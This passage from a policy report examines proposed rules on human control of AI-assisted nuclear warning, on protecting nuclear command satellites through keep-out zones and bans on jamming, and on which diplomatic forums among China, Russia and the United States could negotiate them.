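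The opposite complaint about a broader rule is that it would prohibit useful systems. Software that filters out false missile tracks could make a mistaken launch less likely. Under the fourth clause, it could mark a track as false but not delete it. Some of the benefit would be lost because the crew would still have to look at alarms that were almost certainly wrong, but the clause would also protect against missing a real attack. Su and colleagues note that states fear this mistake, especially if the attack uses stealthy or very fast weapons. A government with that fear would not trust software that could silence an alarm. The rule also leaves maintenance, logistics and most peacetime planning alone, so armed forces could keep many of the benefits of AI.

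Secrecy is the more serious difficulty. If a government declared which software handled its radar data, an enemy would know what to attack. Even the third clause could be awkward for a state with few warning satellites, because admitting that it could not comply would expose a weakness. The drafter can publish the requirement and let each government keep its own classified list of the systems the requirement covers. This protects the details, but rivals would have to take much of the promise on trust until someone finds a way to check it.

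Some facts are worth revealing anyway. The United States already says publicly that it looks for confirmation from more than one kind of sensor, which gives a rival less reason to fear that a single software fault will cause a nuclear attack. A promise that silence never counts as approval would reassure a rival in the same way, and an enemy could learn little from it about where to aim a cyber attack.

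## Writing a rule against interfering with nuclear command satellites

If an enemy jams, blinds or destroys a country's warning satellites, the government may interpret the loss as the start of a nuclear attack, a risk Acton describes as misinterpreted warning. A rule on human control would not address this risk. Officials who want a rule to protect the satellites can borrow wording from older agreements, although their negotiators had other problems in mind.

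### What existing law protects

The closest precedent is the September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Article 3 requires each country to notify the other immediately if it sees signs of interference with its missile warning systems or related communications and the event could create a risk of nuclear war. In June 1985 the two countries signed a "common understanding" relating to the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

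The agreement requires the victim of jamming to notify the other side, but the jamming itself would not break the agreement. If American operators noticed that somebody was jamming a warning satellite, Washington would have to tell Moscow, which could then deny responsibility or discover that one of its own units was doing it. The agreement has no expiry date and neither government is known to have left it, so it should still bind the United States and Russia, but it has never applied to China.

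Later treaties did forbid interference, but only with the "national technical means" that each side used to check the other's compliance. The Soviet Union had earlier tried to stop such observation, for example by shooting down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, according to Al Majalla's *How Satellites Can Save Arms Control*. In 1972 it signed two agreements that banned interference, one on missile defences and one on offensive missiles. Michael Krepon of the Stimson Center calls these the first arms control agreements to protect monitoring satellites. Several later treaties repeated the ban, the last being New START, in Article X. The US government understood "interfere" in that article to include destroying, blinding and jamming.

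On a strict reading, the promise protects equipment only when a state uses it to verify the treaty. A satellite that photographs missile silos clearly qualifies. A warning satellite arguably does too, because its infrared sensors also record missile tests. The promise would not cover a satellite that carries a president's orders to submarines, because that satellite plays no part in verification.

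In practice, the protection was probably wider. Baklitskiy (2023), in *Strategic Stability in Outer Space After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, notes that neither side fully disclosed what its satellites did, so the promise had to cover a broad range of them. An officer who wanted to jam a Russian satellite could not rule out that it was used for verification. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) adds that the promise gave both sides some confidence that nobody was attacking their early-warning systems. Now, if a warning satellite detects interference, analysts have more reason to suspect an attack.

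That protection almost disappeared when New START expired. A narrow version of it probably survives in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. That treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, and neither is known to have done so. But the two sides verify it mainly with seismometers and satellites that watch test sites, so it does little to protect warning satellites. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is still not in force, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026).

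Article IV of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which binds the three largest nuclear powers and has no end date, forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. The Starfish Prime nuclear test shows why this matters, because it damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit and its radiation lingered for five years, according to *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025). *Space Nukes Are Bad* (Acton, 2024) argues that an orbiting Russian nuclear weapon would be dangerous partly because Washington would know that Moscow might use it. An American president who saw the satellite carrying it move during a crisis might want to destroy it first.

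However, Article IV permits conventional weapons in orbit. It also does not cover jamming, cyber attacks, close approaches, or missiles that carry nuclear warheads through space without going into orbit.

### Four possible designs

| Design | What it covers | Main loophole | Supporters | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge not to target NC3 satellites | Any kind of attack, if the text lists them | Nobody has agreed which satellites count | Some researchers | China, unless it gets something in return |
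| Ban on destructive tests | Tests that destroy a satellite | Use in war, and tests that destroy nothing | The United States, which stopped such missile tests in 2022 | Russia and China, which prefer a treaty on weapons in orbit |
| Keep-out distances | Close approaches to listed satellites | Attacks from the ground or through computer networks | Some researchers | Planners who want to threaten an enemy's high satellites |
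| Ban on weapons in orbit | Weapons based in space | Weapons based on the ground, and satellites with two uses | Russia and China | The United States |

The simplest design is a political promise. In *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, an RSIS commentary, Cleobury and Mennesson (2025) propose that the United States, Russia and China pledge not to target one another's NC3 satellites. One government could begin alone, as the United States did with its 2022 moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests. They also cite a tacit Cold War understanding that neither superpower would attack the other's nuclear infrastructure. Baklitskiy explains that decision-makers then assumed an attack on satellites would come just before a nuclear war. That assumption is weaker now because an enemy may attack the same satellites to win a conventional battle.

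"Target" is therefore a poor word for the pledge. Suppose a Chinese commander jams an American communications satellite to cut off an aircraft carrier. The commander could say that the target was the carrier's link, even if nuclear orders use the same satellite. A drafter should name the forbidden acts, such as jamming or damaging a satellite, without mentioning the attacker's purpose.

A ban on destructive tests is much easier to define. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old satellite at an altitude between 465 and 490 kilometres, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter from the debris. But the most important warning and communications satellites are far above that debris, as Defense One's *Nuclear Command-and-Control Satellites Should Be Off Limits* (2021) notes. A test ban would also let a state keep practising by firing interceptors at missiles. Egeli (2021),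 in *Space-to-Space Warfare and Proximity Operations*, points out that any missile defence able to hit a warhead above the atmosphere could also hit a satellite in low orbit. The United States hit one in 2008 with an interceptor fired from a ship.

A test ban will become more relevant as the United States moves missile warning and tracking to orbits of about 1,000 kilometres, where debris from tests could reach the satellites. A ban might also make planners less confident in weapons they have never fully tested. It would still allow a government to use the weapons it has.

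Russia and China have promoted a ban on weapons in orbit since 2008. Their 2014 draft would also forbid the threat or use of force against other parties' satellites, which on paper protects those satellites at any altitude. The United States has long objected that the draft allows states to build ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and has no verification system. Space weapons are also hard to define, since a satellite that can repair another can also damage it.

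Russia's statements have weakened the case for the draft. In September 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN working group that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation", referring to the commercial satellites that Ukraine's armed forces were using. Baklitskiy notes that this seems to contradict the draft's ban on force. If Russia meant jamming, a drafter would need to know whether it regards jamming as force. If it does not, the draft would not cover jamming, the most common kind of attack.

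### How a keep-out zone would work

*Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021), by Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, contains the most detailed proposal. China, Russia and the United States would promise to keep their satellites at least 700 kilometres from one another's listed satellites in high orbits, either geostationary or highly elliptical (Molniya). The promise would be political and would still apply in wartime.

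Satellites sometimes need to move through a zone to reach a new position. The owner would have to give 24 hours' notice, keep the satellite at least 250 kilometres away and minimise its time in the zone. The owner could bring only one satellite at a time into any of the other state's zones, which would make it harder to position several for a sudden attack. In January 2021, setting up the zones would have required the three states to move only seven geostationary satellites.

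The geometry shows how much warning a zone could give. A geostationary satellite circles about 42,164 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, so one degree of longitude along its orbit is

$$\frac{2\pi \times 42{,}164\ \text{km}}{360} \approx 736\ \text{km}$$

Suppose the zone has a radius of 500 kilometres and another satellite drifts towards the one at its centre. At one degree a day, the approaching satellite covers 736 kilometres in 24 hours, so it takes about 16 hours to travel from the edge of the zone to the centre. At five degrees a day, it takes about 3 hours.

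| Drift | Speed | Time to cross 500 km | Warning left if telescopes check every three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1° a day | 31 km/h | 16.3 hours | At least 13 hours |
| 5° a day | 153 km/h | 3.3 hours | Possibly only 15 minutes |

The last column shows the worst case, in which the intruder crosses the edge just after a telescope has checked it. A 700-kilometre zone would add about six and a half hours at the slower speed but only slightly more than one hour at the faster speed. These figures are simplified, because a drifting satellite flies slightly above or below its target and would have to correct its height to hit it.

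Acton and colleagues estimate that a fuel-efficient crossing of their larger zone would take about a day. An attacker could cross it in six hours by burning as much fuel as a communications satellite normally uses in a year to hold its position. A weapon that doesn't have to last for years could burn even more fuel to go faster.

Sixteen hours would give the owner time to check the approach with a second telescope, call the other government and move the satellite, though moving it uses fuel and may disturb its coverage. Three hours would be enough for the call, but operators might have to start moving the satellite before they got an answer. In either case, the warning crew would know that a particular satellite was in danger. If it then stopped transmitting, they would have an explanation other than a nuclear attack. However, a government could also read the approach as preparation for a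 nuclear attack.

A zone gives no warning of a cyber attack, which can reach a satellite through its ground station. It does nothing about jamming from the ground. It does give some protection against a jammer on another satellite, because a signal weakens with the square of the distance. Moving the jammer from 50 kilometres away to 700 would make its signal at the target about 200 times weaker, though a more powerful transmitter could make up some of that loss.

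The proposal also covers only satellites that the three governments own, so a private company's repair satellite could approach without breaking the agreement. Egeli notes that private operators already fly spacecraft that can manoeuvre close to others. Under the Outer Space Treaty, governments are responsible for what their companies do in space, so a drafter could extend the rule to every satellite under a party's authority.

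Acton and colleagues acknowledge that China and Russia appear to want the ability to threaten American satellites in high orbits, and that the United States may want the ability to threaten theirs. American forces depend more on satellites, so a rule against interference seems to favor the United States. But as Russia and China come to rely on their own warning satellites to confirm what their radars detect, they have more to lose from attacks in high orbits.

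### Satellites that serve conventional forces

Any of these rules would require a state at war to spare satellites that are helping its enemy fight. Commanders would probably find this the hardest part to accept, and better drafting won't change that. A government can make such a rule easier to accept by moving its nuclear communications to satellites that do little else.

The satellites that now carry US nuclear orders also serve conventional forces, but between 2017 and 2019 the Air Force decided to split these jobs between two systems in the next generation. One will connect national leaders to the nuclear forces, and the other will give more capacity to units such as army brigades. Wilson and Rumbaugh (2023), in *Reversal of nuclear-conventional entanglement in outer space*, find that this decision resulted more from bureaucratic politics and changes in how the Pentagon buys equipment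 than from a strategic choice by American leaders. They discuss only communications satellites, not the warning satellites, which still serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

If nuclear and conventional command used separate satellites, an enemy could attack the conventional system without cutting off the nuclear one. But the enemy may then be less afraid to attack the conventional system. Suppose, for illustration, that in a war there is a 20% chance of an attack on shared satellites and a 10% chance that such an attack leads to nuclear use. The overall risk is 2%. If separation doubles the chance of an attack to 40% but cuts the chance that it leads to nuclear use to 2%, the overall risk falls to 0.8%. It would return to 2% only if an attack became certain.

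The calculation depends on the enemy believing that nuclear and non-nuclear satellites are separate. A report from the think tank CSIS, cited by Wilson and Rumbaugh, warns that an adversary might not be able to tell the two kinds apart, or might distrust what it was told and attack both. The new nuclear system may also occasionally support non-nuclear forces. If Washington wants rivals to leave the system alone, it will have to limit the system's other uses.

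Separation may save money on the conventional satellites, because they need less protection against the effects of nuclear explosions. But the country then has to build two systems, and sceptics doubted from the start that the change would be both better and cheaper. The United States expects to spend $154 billion on modernising all of NC3 between 2025 and 2034, according to Cleobury and Mennesson. Breaking Defense's *NC3 space systems face critical modernization challenges, new study finds* reports that Hays and Mineiro want the Pentagon to study how separation affects nuclear surety, the assurance that nuclear weapons work when the president orders it and never otherwise. Several of the organisations now buying parts of the system do not specialise in surety.

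Separation changes which satellites an arms control official would discuss first. In a conventional war, a Chinese commander would give up little by sparing a satellite that carries only nuclear orders, but more by sparing a warning satellite, which also helps regional missile defences. Warning satellites matter more for preventing a false alarm, but dedicated communications satellites may be easier to start with.

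### Secret lists and commercial satellites

A state may not want to say which satellites have nuclear roles. Cleobury and Mennesson note that governments have not officially identified, or even formally registered, many of them. Naming a satellite could help an enemy that did not intend to keep a promise not to interfere with it.

The keep-out proposal offers a way around this problem. Each year the three states would exchange confidential lists of government satellites in high orbits without saying what each satellite does, so the nuclear satellites would be hidden among the others. For a satellite missing from the UN register, the owner would have to give only a name and basic details of its orbit, which foreign telescopes can usually observe anyway.

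A long list of satellites is harmless if the parties only have to keep their distance from them. It becomes a problem if the parties also promise not to jam them, because a government could then list every military satellite it has and protect its conventional forces too. The treaty could limit each state's list to, say, twenty satellites. States could still hide important satellites among less important ones, but each ordinary satellite they listed would take a place that another could have had.

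Commercial satellites complicate a rule against interference. Ukraine's armed forces have used Starlink, Iridium and several commercial imaging companies, and the US government has directed some of that work. Hays and Mineiro are concerned about the Space Force's plan to mix commercial, foreign and government satellites. If nuclear messages travelled over a commercial network, Russia might jam it to hinder conventional forces without knowing that it was also interrupting those messages. No rule can sensibly protect a network of thousands of satellites that an enemy's infantry also uses. Instead, a state that wants protection for its nuclear communications should promise to send them only over satellites that it has listed, except in an emergency when those have failed.

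Spreading warning and communications over many satellites in low orbit makes the system harder to destroy, but also harder to cover with a keep-out rule. General Chance Saltzman of the Space Force, whom Hays and Mineiro quote, asked how many satellites an attacker would have to shoot down if nuclear command were spread across 400. Satellites in low orbit constantly cross one another's paths, so a 700-kilometre zone around each would be unworkable. Bans on jamming and on destructive tests would be more useful for them.

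### Missile defence in space

Russia and China are likely to bring up American space-based interceptors in any talks on warning satellites, because the sensors that warn of an attack can also guide interceptors towards the incoming missiles. A promise not to interfere with those sensors would therefore also protect part of a missile defence system that both countries fear could weaken their ability to retaliate.

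Acton and colleagues explain why such a shield would be a tempting target early in a war. Attacking it would be most useful before a nuclear exchange began, so a Russian leader who expected a strike on Russia's nuclear forces would have a reason to attack the shield first. An enemy would have another reason to destroy the interceptors because they might also be able to hit satellites.

In 2021, Acton and colleagues proposed a 15-year treaty that would ban testing and deploying missile defence weapons in space but allow sensors. They estimated that a system that hit missiles while their engines were still burning would need close to a thousand orbiting platforms for global coverage. Interceptors that hit missiles later in flight would need only tens of platforms, but the missiles would have time to release decoys. They concluded that the United States was unlikely ever to deploy a useful system,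 and so would give up little by accepting a ban.

The technical objections may still be right, but a ban has become politically harder now that Washington is funding interceptors for Golden Dome. Acton and colleagues think a ban on testing would be easier to monitor than the rest of a ban. It would be more useful if it came before flight tests begin in 2027. Even in 2021, they expected the Senate to resist a treaty and thought Russia and China would have to make large concessions. Russia might accept limits on new weapons such as the Poseidon underwater drone, and China might stop producing material for warheads.

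If that bargain is out of reach, negotiators could confine the first agreement to high orbits. The interceptors would fly much lower, so the agreement would not restrict them directly. Russia could still object to protecting high-altitude sensors that support the shield. The United States could offer to list only its nuclear communications satellites at first, but this would leave out the warning satellites, whose loss is most likely to look like the start of an attack.

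### A possible text

A short agreement for high orbits might read:

> Each party will give the others a confidential list of up to twenty satellites. No party will damage, blind, jam or break into a listed satellite, its ground stations or its links, in peace or in war. No party will allow a satellite under its authority within 700 kilometres of a listed satellite, except that a single repositioning satellite may come as close as 250 kilometres after a day's notice. A party that sees signs of interference with a listed satellite will tell the others at once, and they will reply without delay. Except in an emergency, each party will send nuclear orders by satellite only over its listed satellites.

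The duty to report interference comes from the 1971 agreement, but this rule would extend it to China and require the other side to answer. The ban on jamming goes further than New START because it would protect satellites whether or not they are used for verification. Military planners would oppose this part of the rule most strongly, since it would forbid the American armed forces to jam some Russian and Chinese communications during a war. A weaker version could ban jamming only in peacetime and physical damage at all times. But ten minutes of jamming during a war may be as dangerous as physical damage, so negotiators should try for the full version first.

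Without waiting for a trilateral agreement, the United States and Russia could confirm that the 1971 duty still applies and tell their satellite operators whom to call. They could also renew the promise not to interfere with each other's verification satellites, a step the Council on Foreign Relations lists among the priorities for new talks. Acton and MacDonald warn in Defense One that negotiating keep-out zones would be next to impossible during a conflict, when governments would need them most.

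## Negotiating among the nuclear-armed states

The draft texts on human control and on satellites would be most valuable if China, Russia and the United States all accepted them. As of December 2026, the three governments are holding no negotiation in which to propose either one. They do have a review conference that meets every five years, an informal group of five states, and a few newer channels that so far consist of little more than a sentence in a summit statement.

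An official can compare these forums with five tests:

1. The states that own the systems have to be present. A rule against jamming warning satellites does little good if the states able to jam them are elsewhere.
2. The mandate has to cover the subject. If the agenda promises "nuclear risks" and nobody has agreed that jamming is one, the delegations may spend their first year on that argument.
3. The way the forum decides has to leave some chance of a result. Under consensus, one government can stop a text for reasons that have nothing to do with it.
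4. Military and technical experts have to be able to speak frankly. Any diplomat can agree that humans should stay in control, but only someone who knows a warning centre can explain whether the crew may overrule its software, and that person will not do so in public.
5. Something has to happen afterwards. At a minimum this means a date for the next meeting and a named official who has to report to it.

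None of the existing forums passes all five.

### The NPT review conferences

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970. It allowed China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States to keep their nuclear weapons but required them to pursue negotiations on disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted international inspections. Almost every state belongs, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

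Members normally meet every five years to review the treaty, after holding preparatory sessions in the preceding years. Three committees draft passages on disarmament, on safeguards against the spread of weapons, and on civilian nuclear energy. The conference president combines these into a final document, which members by custom adopt only if nobody objects. The document records political commitments that governments can cite against each other for decades, but it does not change the treaty.

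The 2026 NPT Review Conference ended on 22 May without an agreed final document. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026) reports that some 130 states took part and could not agree on how to deal with Iran's nuclear programme and the American-Israeli war on Iran. The president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the document forward because there was no consensus. The 2015 conference had failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference failed when Russia rejected passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied. None of these disputes concerned AI or satellites, but any provisions on them would be lost if the draft containing them were not adopted.

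Some invented numbers show how hard the consensus rule is to satisfy. Suppose each of 130 governments has only a 1% chance of finding something in the final document that it can't accept, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody objects is

$$0.99^{130} \approx 27\%$$

With five governments, the chance of agreement would be about 95%. In practice, governments act in blocs and bargain over their objections, so the odds could be much better or worse. But a commitment on AI in the final document will be adopted only if governments accept the whole document, including the paragraphs on Iran.

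The conferences have been more useful as occasions for governments to submit their own papers, which don't need anyone else's consent. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their promise on human control in a joint paper for the 2022 conference, and the promise stood even though the conference failed. In 2026 Russia and the United States both described their policies on human involvement in national reports. An official could therefore use the next review cycle to ask each nuclear-weapon state for a short annual statement on the same few points, such as whether silence can ever count as approval in its command system. Other members could compare the answers, and would also learn something if a state refused to answer.

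### Whether AI belongs in the NPT

One reason to bring AI into the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review process is that a nuclear war started by a software fault in Russia or the United States would harm states that gave up nuclear weapons under the treaty. The NPT conference is the main place where those states can question the five nuclear-weapon states about this risk. In the action plan that the 2010 conference adopted, the nuclear-weapon states undertook to reduce the risk of accidental use of nuclear weapons. A false alarm from a machine-learning system is plainly such a risk, so members could discuss AI in nuclear command under that existing commitment.

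Opponents worry about overloading the treaty. The review process already has to balance disarmament, safeguards and nuclear energy, and it has failed three times in a row. Each new subject gives some state another reason to object. Many non-nuclear states also suspect that the five would rather talk about risk than disarmament. They may see a long debate on human control as a way to avoid discussing warheads, or worry again that it legitimises nuclear use.

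The worry about consensus is weaker than it looks, because leaving AI out would not have saved any of the last three conferences. The suspicion about disarmament is harder to answer. Drafters could partly address it by presenting AI as another reason to lower alert levels, which non-nuclear states have long wanted.

Threats to satellites are less suited to discussion under the NPT. Any discussion of warning satellites would soon turn to missile defence, and most NPT members have neither warning satellites nor weapons to use against them. The treaty also covers only nuclear weapons, materials and energy, so a government that wanted to keep jamming off the agenda could argue that the subject belongs in a space forum.

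A more cautious proposal would start with AI for safeguards. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that non-nuclear states are not diverting material to weapons, which involves reviewing large amounts of camera footage and satellite imagery. Software can pick out the frames that need a closer look. The conference already has a committee with a mandate for safeguards, so members would not have to negotiate a new one, and most of them would have a direct interest in the subject.

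Discussing safeguards software would also teach delegates about warning systems. Diversion of nuclear material, like nuclear attack, is rare, so inspectors face the same problem with false alarms as warning crews. They must also decide when they may overrule the software and how to test it on events with few real examples. But safeguards mostly apply to the non-nuclear states, so if the talks covered nothing else, the five nuclear-weapon states would spend several years examining other countries' software without discussing their own.

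### The P5 process

The five nuclear-weapon states also talk among themselves, in what diplomats call the P5 process. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes informal discussions since 2010 between senior nuclear policy officials, sometimes at deputy-minister level and sometimes between technical experts. The sessions have been infrequent, and heads of state have never taken part.

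The group's two well-known products are a 2015 glossary of nuclear terms, which China coordinated, and a joint statement that the five leaders issued in January 2022. The statement said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a formula that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first used in 1985. Seven weeks after that statement, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and began to make nuclear threats.

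France currently holds the chair. On 27 April 2026 its foreign minister told the NPT conference that the five would be urged to discuss measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, the entry into force of the nuclear test ban, and talks on strategic stability that might lead to a new security framework. The minister's list includes neither AI nor satellites. Both would fit under strategic risks, but an official would have to persuade the French chair to name them there.

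The five met in New York in the week of 5 October, on the sidelines of the UN committee on disarmament. Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the purpose was to understand one another's nuclear doctrines and postures. None of the five governments has publicly said what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything. At a public event on 8 October, Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, repeated the accusation that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in 2020. Several diplomats called his presentation confrontational. Testing is likely to take up much of the group's time as long as that accusation stands.

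The P5 process does fairly well on the first and fourth tests. It includes the three states with the most developed warning systems, and its meetings are private and can include technical experts. Five states can reach consensus more easily than 130. It does badly on follow-through, because nobody outside the meetings can tell whether a government made a promise, let alone kept it.

These strengths and weaknesses make the group better suited to agreeing on definitions than to negotiating limits. The five already have a glossary, and they could extend it to terms such as "human control", "decision support" and "interference with a satellite". Russia objects to several of the usual terms, and China uses "autonomous" in a narrow sense of its own. Agreed definitions would let governments tell whether they mean the same thing when they make the same promise. The five could also compare lists of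 the "critical" actions that need a human, even if they kept the lists confidential.

India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel are absent, and this matters more for AI and satellites than it did for most Cold War arms control. India has destroyed a satellite in a test. Missiles fired between India and Pakistan would arrive within minutes, so both countries may find automated warning attractive. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of SIPRI's 2026 yearbook, India had twelve warheads deployed on missiles by January 2026, up from none a year earlier. The association adds that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, conventional strikes hit Pakistani sites that housed parts of the nuclear weapons programme. This is close to what Acton calls entanglement.

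The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT can't simply invite India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan to their talks, because many NPT members would object to anything that looked like recognising a sixth. All four can speak in the UN General Assembly, but its resolutions on military AI are not binding.

India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of those installations every January since 1992. They could add ground stations for warning and command to the lists without involving other countries. The lists are confidential, so outsiders cannot know whether they included the sites struck in 2025. The two governments have kept exchanging lists through several crises, which is encouraging for the similar exchange of satellite lists that Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi propose.

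### Washington and Moscow

The most suitable forum for negotiating on satellites and AI is the US-Russian strategic stability dialogue, which no longer meets. Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin started it in June 2021, and at its second meeting, that September, their delegations set up two working groups. One was to deal with principles and objectives for future arms control, and the other with "capabilities and actions with strategic effects", a title broad enough to cover satellite jamming, cyber attacks on warning centres and software that finds mobile missiles.

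The dialogue met three times under Biden. The Arms Control Association says Washington broke it off after the invasion of Ukraine, before either group had published a text. In October 2026 Sergei Ryabkov, the Russian deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, said that Russia and the United States had no arms control dialogue apart from occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events, according to RIA Novosti's *У России и США нет диалога по контролю над вооружениями, заявил Рябков* (2026).

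An official could propose restarting only the second working group. Both governments have accepted its title, so they would not have to argue about its mandate. After reaffirming the 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems, the group could discuss what each side would do if a satellite failed during a crisis. China would not take part, but the two states with forces ready to launch on warning would.

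The main argument against restarting the meetings is that it would reward Russia while it is still at war with Ukraine, and alarm European governments that already distrust Washington's contacts with Moscow. They have some reason for concern, because a Russian government could present the meetings as a return to normal relations and give nothing in exchange. But the superpowers signed the 1971 agreement while American troops were fighting in Vietnam against an army that the Soviet Union supplied. In May 1972 Richard Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, and later that month he signed the first agreements on missiles and missile defence in Moscow. Both sides judged that an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster whatever happened in Vietnam. The same reasoning applies to Ukraine, perhaps with more force, because Ukrainian drones have already hit Russian warning radars.

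### Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have talked about nuclear weapons and AI through several separate channels, and no single one covers both subjects well.

The United States and China last met formally on nuclear arms control in November 2023, when American officials sought practical steps to reduce nuclear and space risks. China did not agree to another round, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2026 officials from both countries met quietly on the sidelines of other meetings to discuss the alleged Chinese test. In October CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials then denied this to the Arms Control Association. Quiet talks let officials speak frankly, but they leave no record that either side has to accept.

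The United States and China have a separate channel for AI. In May 2024 their diplomats and security officials met in Geneva for a first round of talks on AI, and six months later Biden and Xi issued their Lima statement on nuclear decisions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, recounts that American officials proposed the current dialogue in September 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. China's commerce ministry described the first exchange as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

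After Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments published what they had agreed. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the commitments are to:

- hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November 2026
- establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"
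- conclude a memorandum between the two militaries on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible"

The ministry gave no further details on any of the three. The American version of the first two is nearly identical but uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI". Neither text mentions nuclear weapons or satellites, and neither defines an incident.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also hoped the dialogue would prevent misunderstandings. The November exchange was supposed to follow, but by early December neither government appeared to have confirmed that it took place. Bessent's account of an understanding on humans in military decisions,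 from the Shenzhen summit, is still the only substantive news.

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, since they don't limit anyone's AI and have no means of enforcement or verification. That is the right standard, but they may not meet it for nuclear command. The treasury and commerce officials who lead the talks know about chips and perhaps about commercial models, but they can't discuss how a warning crew handles an alarm. The mandate is vague, which is partly an advantage because it leaves room for an American negotiator to propose nuclear warning as an agenda item. The negotiator could do so in China's own words, since China warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation".

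The incident channel needs the most work. Suppose Chinese software mistakes a space launch for a missile attack. The crew rejects the alarm, but the People's Liberation Army has already moved some missiles out of their garrisons, and American satellites see the movement. A quick message from Beijing could keep Washington from misreading it. But under the September text nobody knows whether this is an "AI incident", which office would send the message, or how soon the other side must answer. China would also have to admit in the message that its warning system had a fault, and it might well prefer to call the movement an exercise.

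A hotline helps only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Moscow and Washington formed such a habit with their hotline, which operators on both sides test every hour by exchanging harmless texts. The AI channel would need the same routine, with staff on duty day and night and a fixed time for replies.

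For warning satellites, the planned memorandum between the two militaries looks more promising than the AI channel because its parties would include both the people who operate the satellites and those who might attack them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". If the text is still open, an official should try to add a sentence requiring each military to tell the other immediately about signs of interference with warning systems. This would extend the central duty of the 1971 agreement to China without requiring either side to identify any satellites.

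### What the three presidents promised at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of their short joint declaration. Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promise that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

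The declaration sets no date, level or place for this dialogue and does not mention AI or space. At a news conference afterwards, Putin acknowledged that the text set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level.

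Russian officials then gave rather different accounts of what would follow. According to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026), Ryabkov said on 20 November that the summit might become "a certain starting point", but that there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or among the three countries. Five days later Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that the three foreign ministries would keep working on the subjects raised at Shenzhen and might return to nuclear risks (Life.ru, *Ушаков*, 2026). Neither official named a date, and their statements are compatible if Ryabkov meant a negotiation and Ushakov meant conversations between diplomats.

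Still, the declaration is of some practical use, because officials in all three capitals can now cite their own president when they ask for a meeting on nuclear risks. "Nuclear risks" is also a better heading than "arms control", since it does not suggest cuts in warheads and clearly covers false alarms. But the talks could end up being mostly about the other half of the sentence, other countries' nuclear programmes. All three governments want to discuss those programmes, Iran's above all, and that is a more comfortable subject than their own command systems.

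The dialogue is the only one of these forums with exactly the three states needed for a satellite keep-out agreement. There is nothing yet to assess on the other tests. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, an American official should try to get a name and a date for a first working meeting, and leave the agenda for later.

### The Chinese and Russian conditions

China has long refused three-way talks with Russia and the United States on reducing nuclear weapons, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. It has traditionally held that they must first make deep cuts. At the NPT conference in April 2026, China's director-general for disarmament, Sun Xiaobo, said that China had "no interest" in the strategic stability talks Washington was proposing. Sun saw them as an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament to others.

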